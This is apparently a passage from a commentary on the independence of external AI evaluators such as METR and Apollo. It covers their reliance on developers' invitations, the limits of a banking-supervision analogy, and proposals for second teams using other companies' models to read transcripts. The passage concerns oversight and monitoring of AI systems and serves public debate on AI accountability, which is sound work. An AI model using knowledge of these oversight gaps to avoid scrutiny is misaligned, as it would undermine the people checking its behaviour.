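Everyone else has to trust a very small group of readers, whom the developer has usually chosen. One organisation, METR, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, placed a team inside the company, investigated OpenAI's most serious incident and agreed to assess its largest training run. METR takes no payment for this kind of assessment, but it needs the companies to keep inviting it. Its investigators have been open about how that affected their drafting, which is reassuring about their honesty but also confirms that the pressure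 is real.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators station inspectors permanently inside the largest banks. But bank inspectors have legal authority, and a bank can't end the arrangement because it dislikes their findings. Outside the EU, little prevents an AI developer from ending its arrangement for that reason.

METR and Apollo can say what they weren't able to see, which at least tells the public where the gaps are. That doesn't help if they misread what they did see. To catch such mistakes, a second team would need to examine the same transcripts, preferably with a different company's model doing most of the reading. OpenAI's condition in METR's earlier test, that only its own models could read GPT-5's reasoning, would rule out using another company's model.
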